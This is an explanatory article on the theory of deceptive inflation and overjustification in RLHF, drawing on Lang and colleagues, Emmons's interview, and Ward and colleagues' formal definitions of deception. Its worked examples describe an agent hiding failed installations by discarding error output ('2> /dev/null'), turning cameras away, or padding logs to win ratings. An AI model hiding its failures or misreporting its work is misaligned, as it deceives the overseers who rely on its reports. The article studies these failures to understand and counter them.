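Deceptive inflation requires both inflating behaviour and that the agent look better overall. The robot hand shows why the first condition isn't enough. Suppose the evaluator is 82% sure that a hand over the ball has grasped it, and the robot deliberately knocks the ball away in nine episodes out of ten and places its hand in front of the ball in the tenth. Its average E+ is 0.082, against 0 for a robot that always tries to grasp the ball. But its apparent value is also only 0.082, against 0.41 for always trying. The evaluator overrates one episode in ten but still ranks this robot far below the other, so training would not favour it.

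The first condition of overjustification is justifying behaviour. In a forum post about the paper, Lang calls this harmless on its own, or even good, because the human knows more about what the agent does well. It becomes a failure when providing the information does more harm than the information is worth, and true value falls. Lang's example is a child who has to vacuum the house and follows the parents around, cleaning whichever room they are in. The parents see more of the work, but the child cleans no more than before, and the noise bothers them.

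Deceptive inflation does not require any loss of true value. An agent that works exactly as well as the reference policy meets the definition if it also hides its occasional failures and this improves its ratings. An agent that gives up true value to inform the human meets the definition of overjustification even if it gets worse ratings than the reference policy, although a naive learner would not choose that agent over the reference.

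One policy can meet both definitions. Compared with trying to grasp the ball, parking the hand raises E+ from 0 to 0.82 and the apparent value from 0.41 to 0.82, which is deceptive inflation. It also lowers E- from 0.09 to 0 and the true value from 0.50 to 0, which is overjustification. Overjustification is a poor label here, since E- fell only because the successes disappeared, as with the agent that stopped after Python.

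Lang and colleagues describe typical forms of each failure. In deceptive inflation, an agent can do something harmful where the human cannot see it, such as stealing money or manipulating experimental data, so that it can later do something impressive in full view, such as depositing the money or presenting positive results. It can also limit what the human sees by turning a camera away or changing what a program logs. An agent overjustifies if it prefers a less effective action because the human can see it, or if it uses time or the human's attention to provide information that the human values less than that time or attention.

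### Deception without intent

In the interview with Filan, Scott Emmons illustrated both failures by imagining himself as a boy who had to clean the house but wanted to go out and play. Sweeping dirt under the couch would be deceptive inflation. Taking a detour through the living room with the broom, so that his parents could see him working, would be overjustification. The detour would slow the cleaning, and his parents would rather watch television than see him work.

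A PhD student whose supervisor sees only a few slides each week could fail in the same two ways. If the student leaves out experiments that contradict the main result, the supervisor overrates the project. If the student spends two days a week polishing slides about work that is going well, the supervisor stops underrating the work, but the project loses two days of research each week. The natural reference in both cases is a student who does the most valuable research and reports it in the ordinary way.

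The word "overjustification" comes from the overjustification effect in psychology, which Lang and colleagues take from a 1995 book by Deci and Flaste. In this effect, people come to depend on an outside reward to keep working at a task. The link is loose because the agent in the theory has no inner motivation to lose. Emmons explained to Filan that "justification" means reducing the human's underestimation, and "over" means doing so at the expense of the task.

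The definition of deceptive inflation has a closer source in Park and colleagues (2024), who define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Lang and colleagues translate this phrase by phrase. The false belief is an overestimate of the return. It is systematic if it shows up in the average over all the episodes the policy produces, and the agent induces it if the average overestimate is higher than under the reference policy. The outcome the agent pursues is a higher apparent value.

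An early version of the paper also gave a broader definition, in which a policy is deceptive if it raises some measure of the human's error and does at least as well as the reference policy on some objective. The error could concern something other than the return, such as whether the agent ever entered a forbidden state. Deceptive inflation is the special case with E+ as the error and J_obs as the objective.

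Some other formal definitions of deception require intent. Lang leaves it out, arguing that the end result is the same for the human. Lang also places the behaviour at or above the third level of a four-level scale that biologists use for deception in animals. At the third level, an animal learns from experience that a misleading signal benefits it. At the fourth, the animal takes account of what others believe, and Lang does not rule out that RLHF could produce this.

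This defence is sound for someone who wants to know whether to trust their ratings, but weaker for someone who wants to predict what the agent will do next. The definition does not distinguish between a policy that has learned by trial and error that one command produces good ratings, which may do nothing misleading elsewhere, and a policy that models the human's beliefs, which could find new ways to mislead.

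### Why at least one failure must occur

The central result is a lemma about any two policies, π and π_ref. If π has a lower true value and a higher apparent value than π_ref, then π shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π_ref.

The proof of Lang and colleagues starts from the identity J_obs − J = E+ − E-, which holds for every policy. By assumption, J_obs(π) − J_obs(π_ref) and J(π_ref) − J(π) are both positive, so their sum is positive:

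[J_obs(π) − J_obs(π_ref)] + [J(π_ref) − J(π)] > 0

Putting the two terms about π together, and the two terms about π_ref together, gives

[J_obs(π) − J(π)] − [J_obs(π_ref) − J(π_ref)] > 0

The identity turns each bracket into a difference of errors:

[E+(π) − E-(π)] − [E+(π_ref) − E-(π_ref)] > 0

Finally, sorting the terms by the type of error gives

[E+(π) − E+(π_ref)] + [E-(π_ref) − E-(π)] > 0

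If two numbers have a positive sum, at least one of them is positive. If E+(π) − E+(π_ref) is positive, then π has a higher overestimation error than the reference. It also has a higher apparent value by assumption, so it shows deceptive inflation. If E-(π_ref) − E-(π) is positive, then π has a lower underestimation error than the reference. It also has a lower true value by assumption, so it shows overjustification.

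Like the identity, the lemma does not depend on the human's beliefs or choice rule. It also holds for noisy observations if G_obs is the average over what the human might see.

### From the lemma to training

Theorem 4.5 applies the lemma to what a naive learner produces. Let π* be a policy with the highest true value and π_obs the policy that the naive learner selects. With deterministic observations and unlimited comparisons, π_obs has the highest apparent value of any policy, by Proposition 4.1, so J_obs(π_obs) is at least J_obs(π*). If π_obs is not itself one of the best policies, then J(π_obs) is lower than J(π*). As long as π* does not tie with π_obs on apparent value, both conditions of the lemma hold, so π_obs shows at least one of the failures relative to π*. (The proof in the appendix of Lang and colleagues prints the inequality between the true values the wrong way round, but this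 is only a slip.)

A bad policy can fit neither definition if its apparent value ties with the reference policy's. Suppose every attempt to grasp the ball works, and the evaluator is certain of a grasp whenever the hand is over the ball. Grasping and parking then both have an apparent value of 1, and the naive learner could settle on either. If it settles on parking, the true value falls from 1 to 0 and the average E+ rises from 0 to 1. This is not deceptive inflation, because the apparent value has not risen, and it is not overjustification, because E- is 0 for both policies. In their early version, Lang and colleagues required only that the apparent value be at least as high as the reference policy's, which would count the parked hand as deceptive inflation. The stricter definition keeps the idea that the agent gains by misleading the human, but the theorem then has to exclude such ties.

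If the naive learner's policy ties with π* on true value, it is also one of the best policies. It may still look better than π*, in which case E+ must be higher, E- must be lower, or both. A higher E+ is still deceptive inflation, but a lower E- is not a failure, because it informs the human without losing true value. Lang applies this to answers that are either right or wrong, judged by a human who is always certain. If training improves the ratings but leaves the share of right answers unchanged, the human must accept a larger share of the wrong answers, reject a smaller share of the right ones, or both.

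The theorem needs deterministic observations because without them Proposition 4.1 does not guarantee that the learner maximises J_obs. In the earlier example with noise, the learner could rank trajectory t above trajectory s, although t had an average apparent return of 1.5 and s had one of 2. Suppose these are also their true returns. Choosing t then loses 0.5 of true value, but E+ and E- are zero for both trajectories, so t shows neither failure. The lemma is still true, but it does not apply here because t has a lower apparent value than s.

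The theorem also applies only to averages. Lang and colleagues point out that π_obs may produce any particular trajectory more or less often than π* does, whatever the human thinks of it, as long as the net effect is deceptive inflation or overjustification. So the theorem does not help find the deceptive episodes in a set of logs.

### How large the errors must be

The lines of the proof give an exact equation as well as an inequality:

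rise in E+ + fall in E- = gain in apparent value + loss of true value

For parking instead of grasping, in the version where half of the attempts work, the left side is 0.82 + 0.09 and the right side is 0.41 + 0.50, so both equal 0.91. The apparent value of π_obs is never lower than that of π*, so the left side is always at least as large as the loss of true value. Li and colleagues restate this bound.

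The equation also limits how much true value can be lost through overjustification alone. An average underestimation error cannot fall below zero, so it can fall by at most its value under the best policy. If E+ does not rise, the loss of true value cannot exceed that amount. The evaluator underrates the best robot policy by only 0.09 on average, so a policy that loses 0.50 must involve deceptive inflation. If the human never underrates the best policy, deceptive inflation is the only failure that training can produce.

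Li and colleagues use the same quantity to decide how heavily to punish an agent when a monitor catches it deceiving. The agent's payoff is its rating minus a penalty. With a perfect check on the monitor's findings, and a best policy that is itself free of deception, their theorem guarantees an honest agent if the average penalty for every deceptive policy is larger than

[J_obs(π) − J(π)] − [J_obs(π*) − J(π*)]

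For the parked hand, the threshold is 0.91. A penalty just above 0.41 would remove its lead in the ratings, but the condition adds a margin equal to the true value lost, here 0.50. Calculating the threshold requires the true values, which the developer does not have in practice.

### Hiding bad luck and revealing good luck

Either failure can concern something the agent did not cause. In Example D.6 of Lang and colleagues, an episode starts in state a, b or c at random and lasts three states. State b always leads to c, and c leads back to itself. The agent has a choice only if it starts in a, where it can go to c directly or through b. The human recognises c but cannot tell a from b.

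This leaves four possible trajectories, which produce three different observations. If the agent starts in a and passes through b, the human sees two unclear states followed by c, which only this trajectory produces. If the agent goes straight from a to c, or starts in b, the human sees one unclear state followed by c twice and can't tell which of the two happened. The fourth trajectory stays in c throughout, and the human can identify it.

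The example doesn't specify numbers, so suppose the discount factor is 0.5, c is worth 0, and the human gives each explanation of the ambiguous observation a probability of one half. The human would reach this belief by Bayes' rule if, for instance, half of all episodes started in a, a quarter started in b, and the human expected the agent to go straight to c half the time.

If starting in a is bad luck, with R(a) = −10 and R(b) = 2, then passing through b gives a return of −10 + 0.5 × 2 = −9, and going straight to c gives −10. An episode that starts in b has a return of 2, so the ambiguous observation appears to have a return of (−10 + 2)/2 = −4. If starting in a is instead good luck, with R(a) = 10 and R(b) = −2, every return changes sign.

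| Start in a | Route | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | Through b | −9 | −9 |
| Bad luck | Straight to c | −10 | −4 |
| Good luck | Through b | 9 | 9 |
| Good luck | Straight to c | 10 | 4 |

An agent that has the bad luck to start in a should pass through b to collect the small reward there, but this would reveal where it started. A naive learner goes straight to c, which gives up 1 unit of return and makes the episode look 5 units better to the human. Half of the episodes start in a, so on average the true value falls by 0.5, the apparent value rises by 2.5 and E+ rises from 0 to 3. The human also underrates the episodes that start in b, but by the same amount under both policies, so E- does not change and the naive learner shows deceptive inflation without overjustification.

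After good luck, the agent should go straight to c. If it does, the human suspects that the episode started in b and underrates it by 6. The naive learner instead passes through b, which lowers the return by 1 but shows the human that the episode started in a. The true value again falls by 0.5 and the apparent value again rises by 2.5. This time, though, the average E- falls from 3 to 0 and E+ stays the same, so this is overjustification without deceptive inflation.

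In both versions, the agent hides or reveals where the episode started, which it cannot influence. The human reasons soundly, and learning how the trained agent behaves does not help them. If the human finds out that the agent always goes straight to c after bad luck, they should reduce the probability that an ambiguous episode started in b from 1/2 to 1/3. The ambiguous observation then looks like −6 instead of −4, which is still better than −9, so further training with these ratings would keep the agent on the same route.

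### Changing the reference policy

Whether an action counts as deceptive depends on the reference policy. In case (c) of the four-action example, the best action, b, has a true value of 8 and an apparent value of 9, while action c has a true value of 2 and an apparent value of 1. Relative to c, action b raises the average E+ from 0 to 1 and has a higher apparent value, so it shows deceptive inflation. Relative to the best policy, which is b itself, it shows no failure, so using c as the reference would mean blaming an agent for choosing the best available action.

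Using the best policy as the reference avoids this, but several policies may tie for the highest true value, and the type of failure can then depend on which one we pick. Suppose two best policies both have a true value and an apparent value of 10. The human judges the first correctly in every episode, but overrates the second by 10 in half of its episodes and underrates it by 10 in the rest. A third policy has a true value of 9, and the human always overrates it by 3. Relative to the first policy, the third shows only deceptive inflation, because E+ rises from 0 to 3 and E- stays at 0. Relative to the second, it shows only overjustification, because E+ falls from 5 to 3 and E- falls from 5 to 0. The theorem is true for both references.

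Filan also objected that the best possible policy might do the task so well that, as a by-product, the human learns many things that are hard to convey. A trained agent that conveys less could then count as deceptive, even though nobody knows how to build an agent that follows the best policy. Emmons answered that the researchers had considered a template into which users could insert any reference policy, such as a helpful agent without those teaching skills. They decided against promoting it because the choice of reference changes the meaning of the definition so much that people could easily insert the wrong one. He still thought there was room for sensible references other than the best policy.

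Filan asked whether the theorem would hold for such references. Emmons thought it would not, and Filan suggested that listeners look for a small counterexample. Case (a) of the four-action example provides one. The naive learner selects action c, which has a true value of 4, although action a is worth 10. The human underrates c by 1. If the reference is action d, which has an average E+ of 1.54 and an average E- of 0, then c has a lower overestimation error and a higher underestimation error than the reference. Action c therefore shows neither failure, even though it is far from optimal.

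The lemma allows any reference policy, but it applies only if the trained policy has a lower true value than the reference, and c is better than d. A developer could therefore use a more modest reference, such as the best policy found so far by slow and careful checking. If training produces a policy that looks better than this reference but is worse, it must show at least one of the failures. If the trained policy is better than the reference, the lemma does not apply, even if much better policies exist.

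### Overjustification as the price of caution

Filan was less convinced that overjustification is something to worry about, because a person who fears that their AI is doing something wrong, or who is designing its successor, might be happy to give up some performance to know what is going on. Emmons agreed that it was not a new danger. He described it as a trade-off between two things people want, and even as a hopeful sign, because the same training that encourages an agent to hide its failures also encourages it to inform the human about what it does well.

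Part of this disagreement disappears once we specify what the reward function includes. Lang assumes that it covers everything the human cares about. If knowing how the agent works has value, for instance because it helps the developer design the next agent, that value belongs in the return, and providing the information is overjustification only if it reduces the rest of the return by more than that value. A developer who leaves this value out will describe useful reporting as a failure.

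Filan suggested that overjustification exists because people reasonably assign some probability to deception, so the agent has to put effort into disproving it. Emmons accepted that the human's caution creates this extra work, but added that some of it is part of learning, since a human who cannot see part of the environment needs information about it before they can give the right feedback. His example was a robot that washes the dishes in a room without a camera and then carries out a porcelain plate to show that it is clean. This wastes time, leaves the plate in the wrong place and risks breaking it, but a human with perfectly calibrated beliefs about the robot could still give it a better rating for doing this.

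Emmons and Filan also discussed a comparison with costly signalling in economics, where someone gives something up to prove that they have a quality others cannot see. Emmons said that he and his colleagues had not had this idea in mind, and he saw one difference. In economics, the sender of the signal bears the loss, whereas an overjustifying agent gets a better rating and the human bears the loss.

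If suspicion leads to overjustification and trust leads to deception, the human might try to choose a level of suspicion that avoids both. Filan described this as finding an equilibrium. A human who thinks the agent has an 80% chance of being deceptive gets an agent that overjustifies, and one who puts the chance at 1% gets an agent that deceives, so accurate beliefs have to match the agent they produce. Emmons said that he and his colleagues had considered choosing the human's beliefs strategically, which would improve behaviour in some cases. Finding matching beliefs would not help in the bad-luck version of Example D.6, where a human with accurate beliefs about an agent that hides its bad luck still rewards it for hiding.

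### Objections about scope

A researcher who commented on Lang's post thought part of the argument was trivial, because no reward based on what the human sees can favour the better of two states that look the same. Lang agreed that the problem would remain even if someone gave the learner the apparent return of every observation.

The objection is right about the origin of the problem, and the lemma is little more than arithmetic. But the definitions sort the resulting losses into two kinds that call for different remedies. A developer who finds deceptive inflation needs to expose what the agent hides, but if the only problem is overjustification, the developer could save money by asking for less proof. This sorting may be too coarse. Lang and colleagues list as open questions whether other problems can occur alongside these two, and whether one could split a single trajectory into deceptive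 and overjustified parts.

The same commenter suggested extending the formalism to people who can see everything but cannot evaluate it, and to people who judge the agent using information from outside the episode. Lang replied that his later work allows for humans who understand less than the AI. He agreed with the point about outside information but was not working on it.

Filan asked whether the trade-off between the two failures was specific to RLHF, since it seemed to him that it should appear wherever people select what looks best to them without understanding everything about it. Emmons thought the mathematics probably supported this, though he wanted to check. The proof of the lemma confirms it, because the proof compares two policies and does not depend on how they were produced. Suppose a company buys the software agent that performed best in a demonstration, believing it to be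 more valuable than a rival product that would in fact have served the company better. The company then overrates the agent it bought by more than it overrates the rival, or underrates it by less, even if neither agent was trained on the company's feedback.

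## Two worked examples: hidden errors and needless logs

Lang and colleagues work through two software-installation tasks in which a naive learner can fail. In Example A the agent can hide its errors, and in Example B it can produce a longer log than the human wants. Both tasks are small enough to calculate exactly which beliefs lead to which failure.

### Example A: hiding a failed installation

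The agent runs commands in a user's terminal, and the human evaluator sees only a log of the output. As in the earlier version of this task, installing the graphics card drivers gives a reward of 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. Driver installation always succeeds. CUDA installation succeeds with probability p if the drivers are already installed and otherwise fails.

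The agent can attempt the CUDA installation with the ordinary command, which logs both successes and failures, or it can add "2> /dev/null", which discards error messages but keeps normal output. With the addition, a success still appears in the log, but a failure leaves no trace. The human may mind a hidden failure more than a visible one because, as Lang and colleagues point out in an early version of their paper, nobody can fix it straight away. A penalty r, which is zero or more, represents this, so a hidden failure subtracts 5 + r.

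If the log contains only a success message for the drivers, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA and hidden the failure. Let h, the human's suspicion, be the probability they give to a hidden failure. The log then has an apparent return of

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

An empty log is ambiguous in the same way, since the agent may have done nothing or may have hidden a failed attempt to install CUDA without the drivers. Lang and colleagues assume the human is equally suspicious of both logs.

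| What the agent did | What the log contains | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 0 | −h(5 + r) |
| Tried CUDA without drivers, hid the error | Nothing | −5 − r | −h(5 + r) |
| Tried CUDA without drivers, showed the error | CUDA error | −5 | −5 |
| Installed drivers and stopped | Driver success | 1 | 1 − h(5 + r) |
| Installed drivers, failed at CUDA, hid the error | Driver success | −4 − r | 1 − h(5 + r) |
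| Installed drivers, failed at CUDA, showed the error | Driver success, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| Installed both, with either command | Both successes | 11 | 11 |

Suppose that CUDA installs half the time, the penalty r is 1 and the human's suspicion is 0.5. The log with only a driver message then looks like a return of 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2. Averaging over successes and failures gives the values of the three policies that install the drivers:

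| Policy (p = 0.5, h = 0.5, r = 1) | J | J_obs | E+ | E- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Try CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The best policy is to try without hiding errors, and the human judges that policy correctly. But the naive learner chooses to hide errors, because a failure appears to be worth −2 when hidden and −4 when visible. Hiding raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent value from 3.5 to 4.5, so it is deceptive inflation. It also lowers the true value to the human by 0.5 on average, because half of the attempts fail and each hidden failure carries the penalty of 1.

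### How suspicious the human has to be

The open and hidden attempts differ only when the installation fails. A visible failure looks like −4 and a hidden one looks like 1 − h(5 + r), so hiding has the higher apparent value if

1 − h(5 + r) > −4, which means h < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, so the naive learner stops hiding errors only if the human is more than about 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The chance of success does not affect this threshold, as long as failure is possible. It affects only the average gain from hiding errors, which is (1 − p) × [5 − h(5 + r)], or 1 in the example.

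The threshold is high because a silent log may also mean that the agent stopped after installing the drivers, which is useful and breaks nothing. Even a modest chance of this makes silence look better to the human than an error message. A larger penalty lowers the threshold, because the error that silence might hide is then worse. The human's suspicion must exceed one half at r = 5, but only one tenth at r = 45.

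If r is zero, the threshold is 1, so the naive learner hides errors unless the human is certain that silence means failure. In this case the human doesn't object to hiding in itself, and the open and hidden attempts have the same true value. Hiding is still deceptive inflation. At p = 0.5 and h = 0.5, it raises the apparent value from 3.5 to 4.75, and the whole increase is overestimation.

### When the installation is not worth trying

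Trying to install CUDA is worthwhile only if 10p − 5(1 − p) is positive, which means p, the probability of success, must be above one third. Below that, the agent should install the drivers and stop, for a return of 1.

A naive learner never chooses to stop, however suspicious or trusting the human is, unless CUDA has no chance at all of installing. An agent that stops always produces the log with only the driver message. An agent that tries CUDA and hides errors produces the same log when it fails and a log worth 11 when it succeeds. Its apparent value is therefore higher by

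p × [11 − (1 − h(5 + r))] = p × [10 + h(5 + r)]

This is positive whenever p is above zero, and it grows as the human becomes more suspicious. Suspicion lowers the apparent value of stopping more than that of hiding, because an agent that stops produces the suspicious log every time.

If the success probability is 0.1, the suspicion is 0.9 and r is still 1, the log with only the driver message now looks like 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4.

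| Policy (p = 0.1, h = 0.9, r = 1) | J | J_obs | E+ | E- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −4.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Try CUDA openly | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | −3.4 | −2.86 | 0.54 | 0 |

The suspicion is above 5/6, so the learner tries CUDA openly instead of hiding errors, although nine attempts in ten fail. A visible failure looks slightly better than the log of an agent that sensibly stopped, because the failure shows that the agent did not attempt the installation secretly. Compared with stopping, the true value falls by 3.5 and the average underestimation error falls from 5.4 to 0, so this is overjustification.

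If the human's suspicion is only 0.5, the learner hides errors instead, because hiding has an apparent value of −0.7, compared with −2 for stopping and −2.5 for trying openly. Lang and colleagues describe this case as deceptive inflation, and E+ does rise from 0 to 2.7. But it also meets their definition of overjustification, because E- falls from 3 to 0 and the true value falls from 1 to −3.4.

Lang and colleagues assume that the human is equally suspicious of the two silent logs, which keeps the algebra short. Dropping this assumption can change what the agent does, though they expect it would reveal no fundamentally new behaviour. If the human's suspicion is 0.9 when the log shows only the drivers but 0.1 when it is empty, an empty log looks like −0.6, better than anything the agent can achieve on average by installing the drivers. The naive learner would then leave even the drivers uninstalled,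 because installing them makes the human suspicious.

### Example B: proving a silent success

In Example B the agent has to install Python and may then install NumPy. With the default settings, the NumPy installation logs errors but is silent if it succeeds. The agent can also ask for a verbose log, which shows that the installation worked but fills the screen with details that the human doesn't want to read. A silent success adds 5 to the return, a verbose success adds 5 − r and a failure subtracts 1. (The values below leave out the reward for Python, which is the same for every policy compared here.)

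If the log contains a success message for Python and nothing about NumPy, the agent may have installed NumPy silently or skipped it. Let t, the human's trust, be the probability they assign to a silent success. The log's apparent return is then 5t. A sceptical human has a low t here and a high h in Example A.

With a success probability of 0.5 and r = 1, the best policy is to install NumPy with the default settings, which has a true value of 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2. A verbose installation has a value of 1.5 and skipping NumPy has a value of 0. A trusting human with t = 0.9 judges them as follows:

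| Policy (p = 0.5, t = 0.9, r = 1) | J | J_obs | E+ | E- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Install with default log | 2 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Install with verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

This is the setting described earlier, in which the naive learner skips NumPy. Skipping it raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so the agent shows both failures at once.

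A sceptical human with t = 0.1 gets a different agent:

| Policy (p = 0.5, t = 0.1, r = 1) | J | J_obs | E+ | E- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Install with default log | 2 | −0.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Install with verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

A silent success now looks to the human as if it is worth only 0.5, while a verbose one looks worth 4, so the agent installs NumPy with a verbose log. This is overjustification. The human judges every episode correctly, but the log, which they would rather not see, lowers the average reward by 0.5.

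The naive learner never chooses the default installation, whatever the human believes. Skipping NumPy always produces the silent log, whereas the default installation produces it only when it succeeds and otherwise produces an error. The choice is therefore between skipping, with an apparent value of 5t, and verbose logging, which the human judges correctly at p(5 − r) − (1 − p). The learner chooses verbose logging if

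t < [p(6 − r) − 1] / 5

For p = 0.5 and r = 1, the threshold is (2.5 − 1)/5 = 0.3. The threshold falls as r, the dislike of verbose logs, increases, and reaches zero at r = 4. Verbose logging is then worth no more than skipping NumPy, so the learner skips NumPy for any human who has even a little trust.

As Scott Emmons explained to Filan, the naive learner in a fully deterministic task ranks all trajectories by how good they look and picks the top one. Example B adds the risk of failure, which can push the learner away from the trajectory that looks best. At t = 0.5, a verbose success appears to be worth 4 and the silent log only 2.5. The agent still skips NumPy, because skipping always yields 2.5, while a verbose attempt fails half the time and averages 1.5.

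### Why more suspicion is not enough

In both examples, a more suspicious human gets an agent at least as good as the one a less suspicious human gets, but in two of the three settings below, that agent is still not the best one.

| Setting (r = 1) | Trusting human gets | Suspicious human gets | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p = 0.5 | Hidden attempt, J = 3 | Open attempt, J = 3.5 | Open attempt, J = 3.5 |
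| CUDA, p = 0.1 | Hidden attempt, J = −3.4 | Open attempt, J = −2.5 | Stop after drivers, J = 1 |
| NumPy, p = 0.5 | No attempt, J = 0 | Verbose attempt, J = 1.5 | Default attempt, J = 2 |

When CUDA is worth installing, suspicion works because the best policy never produces the ambiguous log, so the human can rate that log as low as they like without affecting an honest agent. In the other two settings, the best policy does produce the ambiguous log, so a low rating punishes good behaviour as well as bad.

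Accurate beliefs about the trained agent don't solve this because, as with the robot hand, further training changes the agent. If CUDA is unlikely to install and the human knows that the agent sensibly stops after the drivers, their suspicion should be zero. But hiding errors then has an apparent value of 2, against 1 for stopping, so more training on this human's ratings teaches the agent to hide errors. Once the human finds out, their suspicion should rise to 1, and the next round of training produces attempts to install CUDA with errors left visible, most of which fail.

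In the NumPy example, justified trust in the default installation likewise leads to an agent that skips NumPy, and the resulting distrust leads to verbose logs.

When CUDA is worth installing, by contrast, open attempts can continue. The agent never produces the log with only a driver message, so the human sees nothing that contradicts their suspicion. But they have to stay suspicious of something that no longer happens. If years of open attempts lead them to lower their suspicion below 5/6, further training would favour hiding errors again.

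In other tasks, suspicion can make the agent worse. Lang and colleagues give a small example (D.8) in which an agent starts in state S and has three steps to reach and stay in a final state T. It can go straight to T or pass through A, B or C on the way. Waiting in T is good, A is very bad, and B and C are neutral. The human recognises B and C but can't tell A from T.

Suppose each step in T is worth 1 and A is worth −10. Going straight to T gives a return of 3, passing through B gives 2 and passing through A gives −8. If the human sees neither B nor C, and believes with probability b that the agent went straight to T, the apparent return is 3b − 8(1 − b) = 11b − 8. This exceeds 2 only if b is above 10/11. If the human is less than about 91% sure, the agent therefore makes a pointless detour through B or C to show that it avoided A.

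If the human is more than 91% sure, the agent has no reason to take the detour, but there is a worse risk. Going straight to T looks the same to the human as passing through A, so a learner that scores whole trajectories gives both routes the same top score. Training might then produce either the best route, with a return of 3, or the one through A, with a return of −8. The suspicious human gives up 1 unit of return but is safe from A.

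### Testing the thresholds in simulation

Lang and colleagues checked both examples with a simulated human who follows the theory exactly. Example A has eight possible trajectories, which form 28 pairs. For each pair, they calculated the probability that the simulated human would prefer one trajectory to the other, given the human's beliefs about the logs. They then used logistic regression to train a reward model, just a list with one score for each state, to predict these probabilities. Training ran for 300 passes over a shuffled dataset containing 13.5 copies of the 28 pairs, or 113,400 updates.

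From the learned scores, they calculated the best policy by value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. They repeated the procedure 10 times for each of the four settings of p, r and belief in the table above. Every run produced the policy with the highest apparent value. In one CUDA setting the learner hid errors, and in the other it openly tried a bad CUDA installation. In one NumPy setting it skipped NumPy, and in the other it produced verbose logs.

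The researchers then varied the penalty r and the human's belief while keeping the success probability at 0.5. In Example A, the learner switched from hiding errors to open attempts exactly where the formula 5/(5 + r) predicts. In Example B, its choice between verbose logging and skipping NumPy matched the formula in all but four cases, where it chose verbose logging although skipping had the higher apparent value.

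This test is tiny and entirely synthetic. The "human" is a formula with beliefs that the researchers chose, and the learner receives exact probabilities instead of a limited number of choices. The agreement confirms that the calculations are right and that ordinary reward learning can reach the predicted policies. It provides no evidence about what people believe when they read a silent log, or how often a language model would find such a trick. The researchers kept the success probability at 0.5 while varying the other numbers, so they tested the bad CUDA installation at only one setting. Lang and colleagues deliberately kept the examples simple, and they expect the same effect in practice to be hidden in larger systems with logs of thousands of lines.

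The four mismatches probably come from the reward model, which has to give each state one fixed score. In Example A this restriction does no harm. Installing the drivers first raises the apparent return by 1 whether the agent then stops, fails openly or fails secretly, so one score for the drivers fits every case. (This depends on the assumption that the human is equally suspicious of the two silent logs.)

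No fixed scores fit Example B, because an error message about NumPy counts against the agent more if Python is already installed. The reward model therefore tends to score stopping too low and a failed attempt too high. Both errors favour attempting the installation over skipping it, and all four mismatches go in that direction. If r is below 4, the mistake benefits the human, because a verbose installation is then worth more than none.

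Emmons suggested to Filan that scoring states could also reduce overjustification. A learner might work out from the human's rankings which states they value, then produce those states without the display the human dislikes. The learner in the simulation scored states but still produced verbose logs for the sceptical human. In Example B, a silent success and a verbose success are separate states, and the sceptical human's choices give the silent one a low score. Emmons's idea would need a reward model that scores the installed package separately from the clutter in the log, and feedback showing that the package is valuable even when the log is silent.

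## Other formal tests for misleading behaviour

In Example A, the agent that hides its installation errors shows deceptive inflation, whether or not it meant to mislead anyone. Other researchers have based their definitions of deception on intention, on what the listener loses, or on how an agent can steer a learner's estimate of what people value. By some of these definitions, the agent in Example A does not deceive the human.

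We can compare them in the earlier setting where CUDA installs half the time, the human's suspicion of a silent log is 0.5 and the penalty for hiding a failure is 1. A failed installation then has an apparent return of −2 if the agent hides it and −4 if it doesn't, and a successful one has an apparent return of 11 either way.

### Intentionally causing a false belief

A common philosophical definition is that to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one does not share. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, turn this into mathematics. A structural causal game is a diagram of variables connected by arrows. Some variables are facts about the environment, some are the players' decisions and some are their payoffs, and the arrows show what affects what and what each player can observe. The same researchers developed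 the definition further with Tom Everitt in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). A player S deceives a player T about a proposition φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

A player believes φ if they act as though they knew φ was true and would have acted differently if they had known it was false. Because belief is defined by behaviour, the definition can apply to software without settling whether software has a mind.

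Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and an attacker, who can't see which, wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for taking the action that suits its strength, which is retreating if it is weak. In one equilibrium, the defender always stands its ground and the attacker attacks only if the defender retreats. When the defender is weak, the attacker behaves as they would if they knew it was strong, so they falsely believe that it is strong. The defender does the same thing whether it is strong or weak, so by this definition it does not believe that it is strong. It stands its ground to prevent the attack, so all three conditions hold.

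That last step needs a test for intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) works one out in detail. An agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had it been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would no longer want the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still want the fire, so the loss of the car was a side effect.

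The formal test compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π̂, taken from a reference set of policies that the agent could have followed instead. It looks for the smallest set of outcomes, in the fewest circumstances, for which

average payoff of π ≤ average payoff of π̂ with those outcomes fixed as they would be under π

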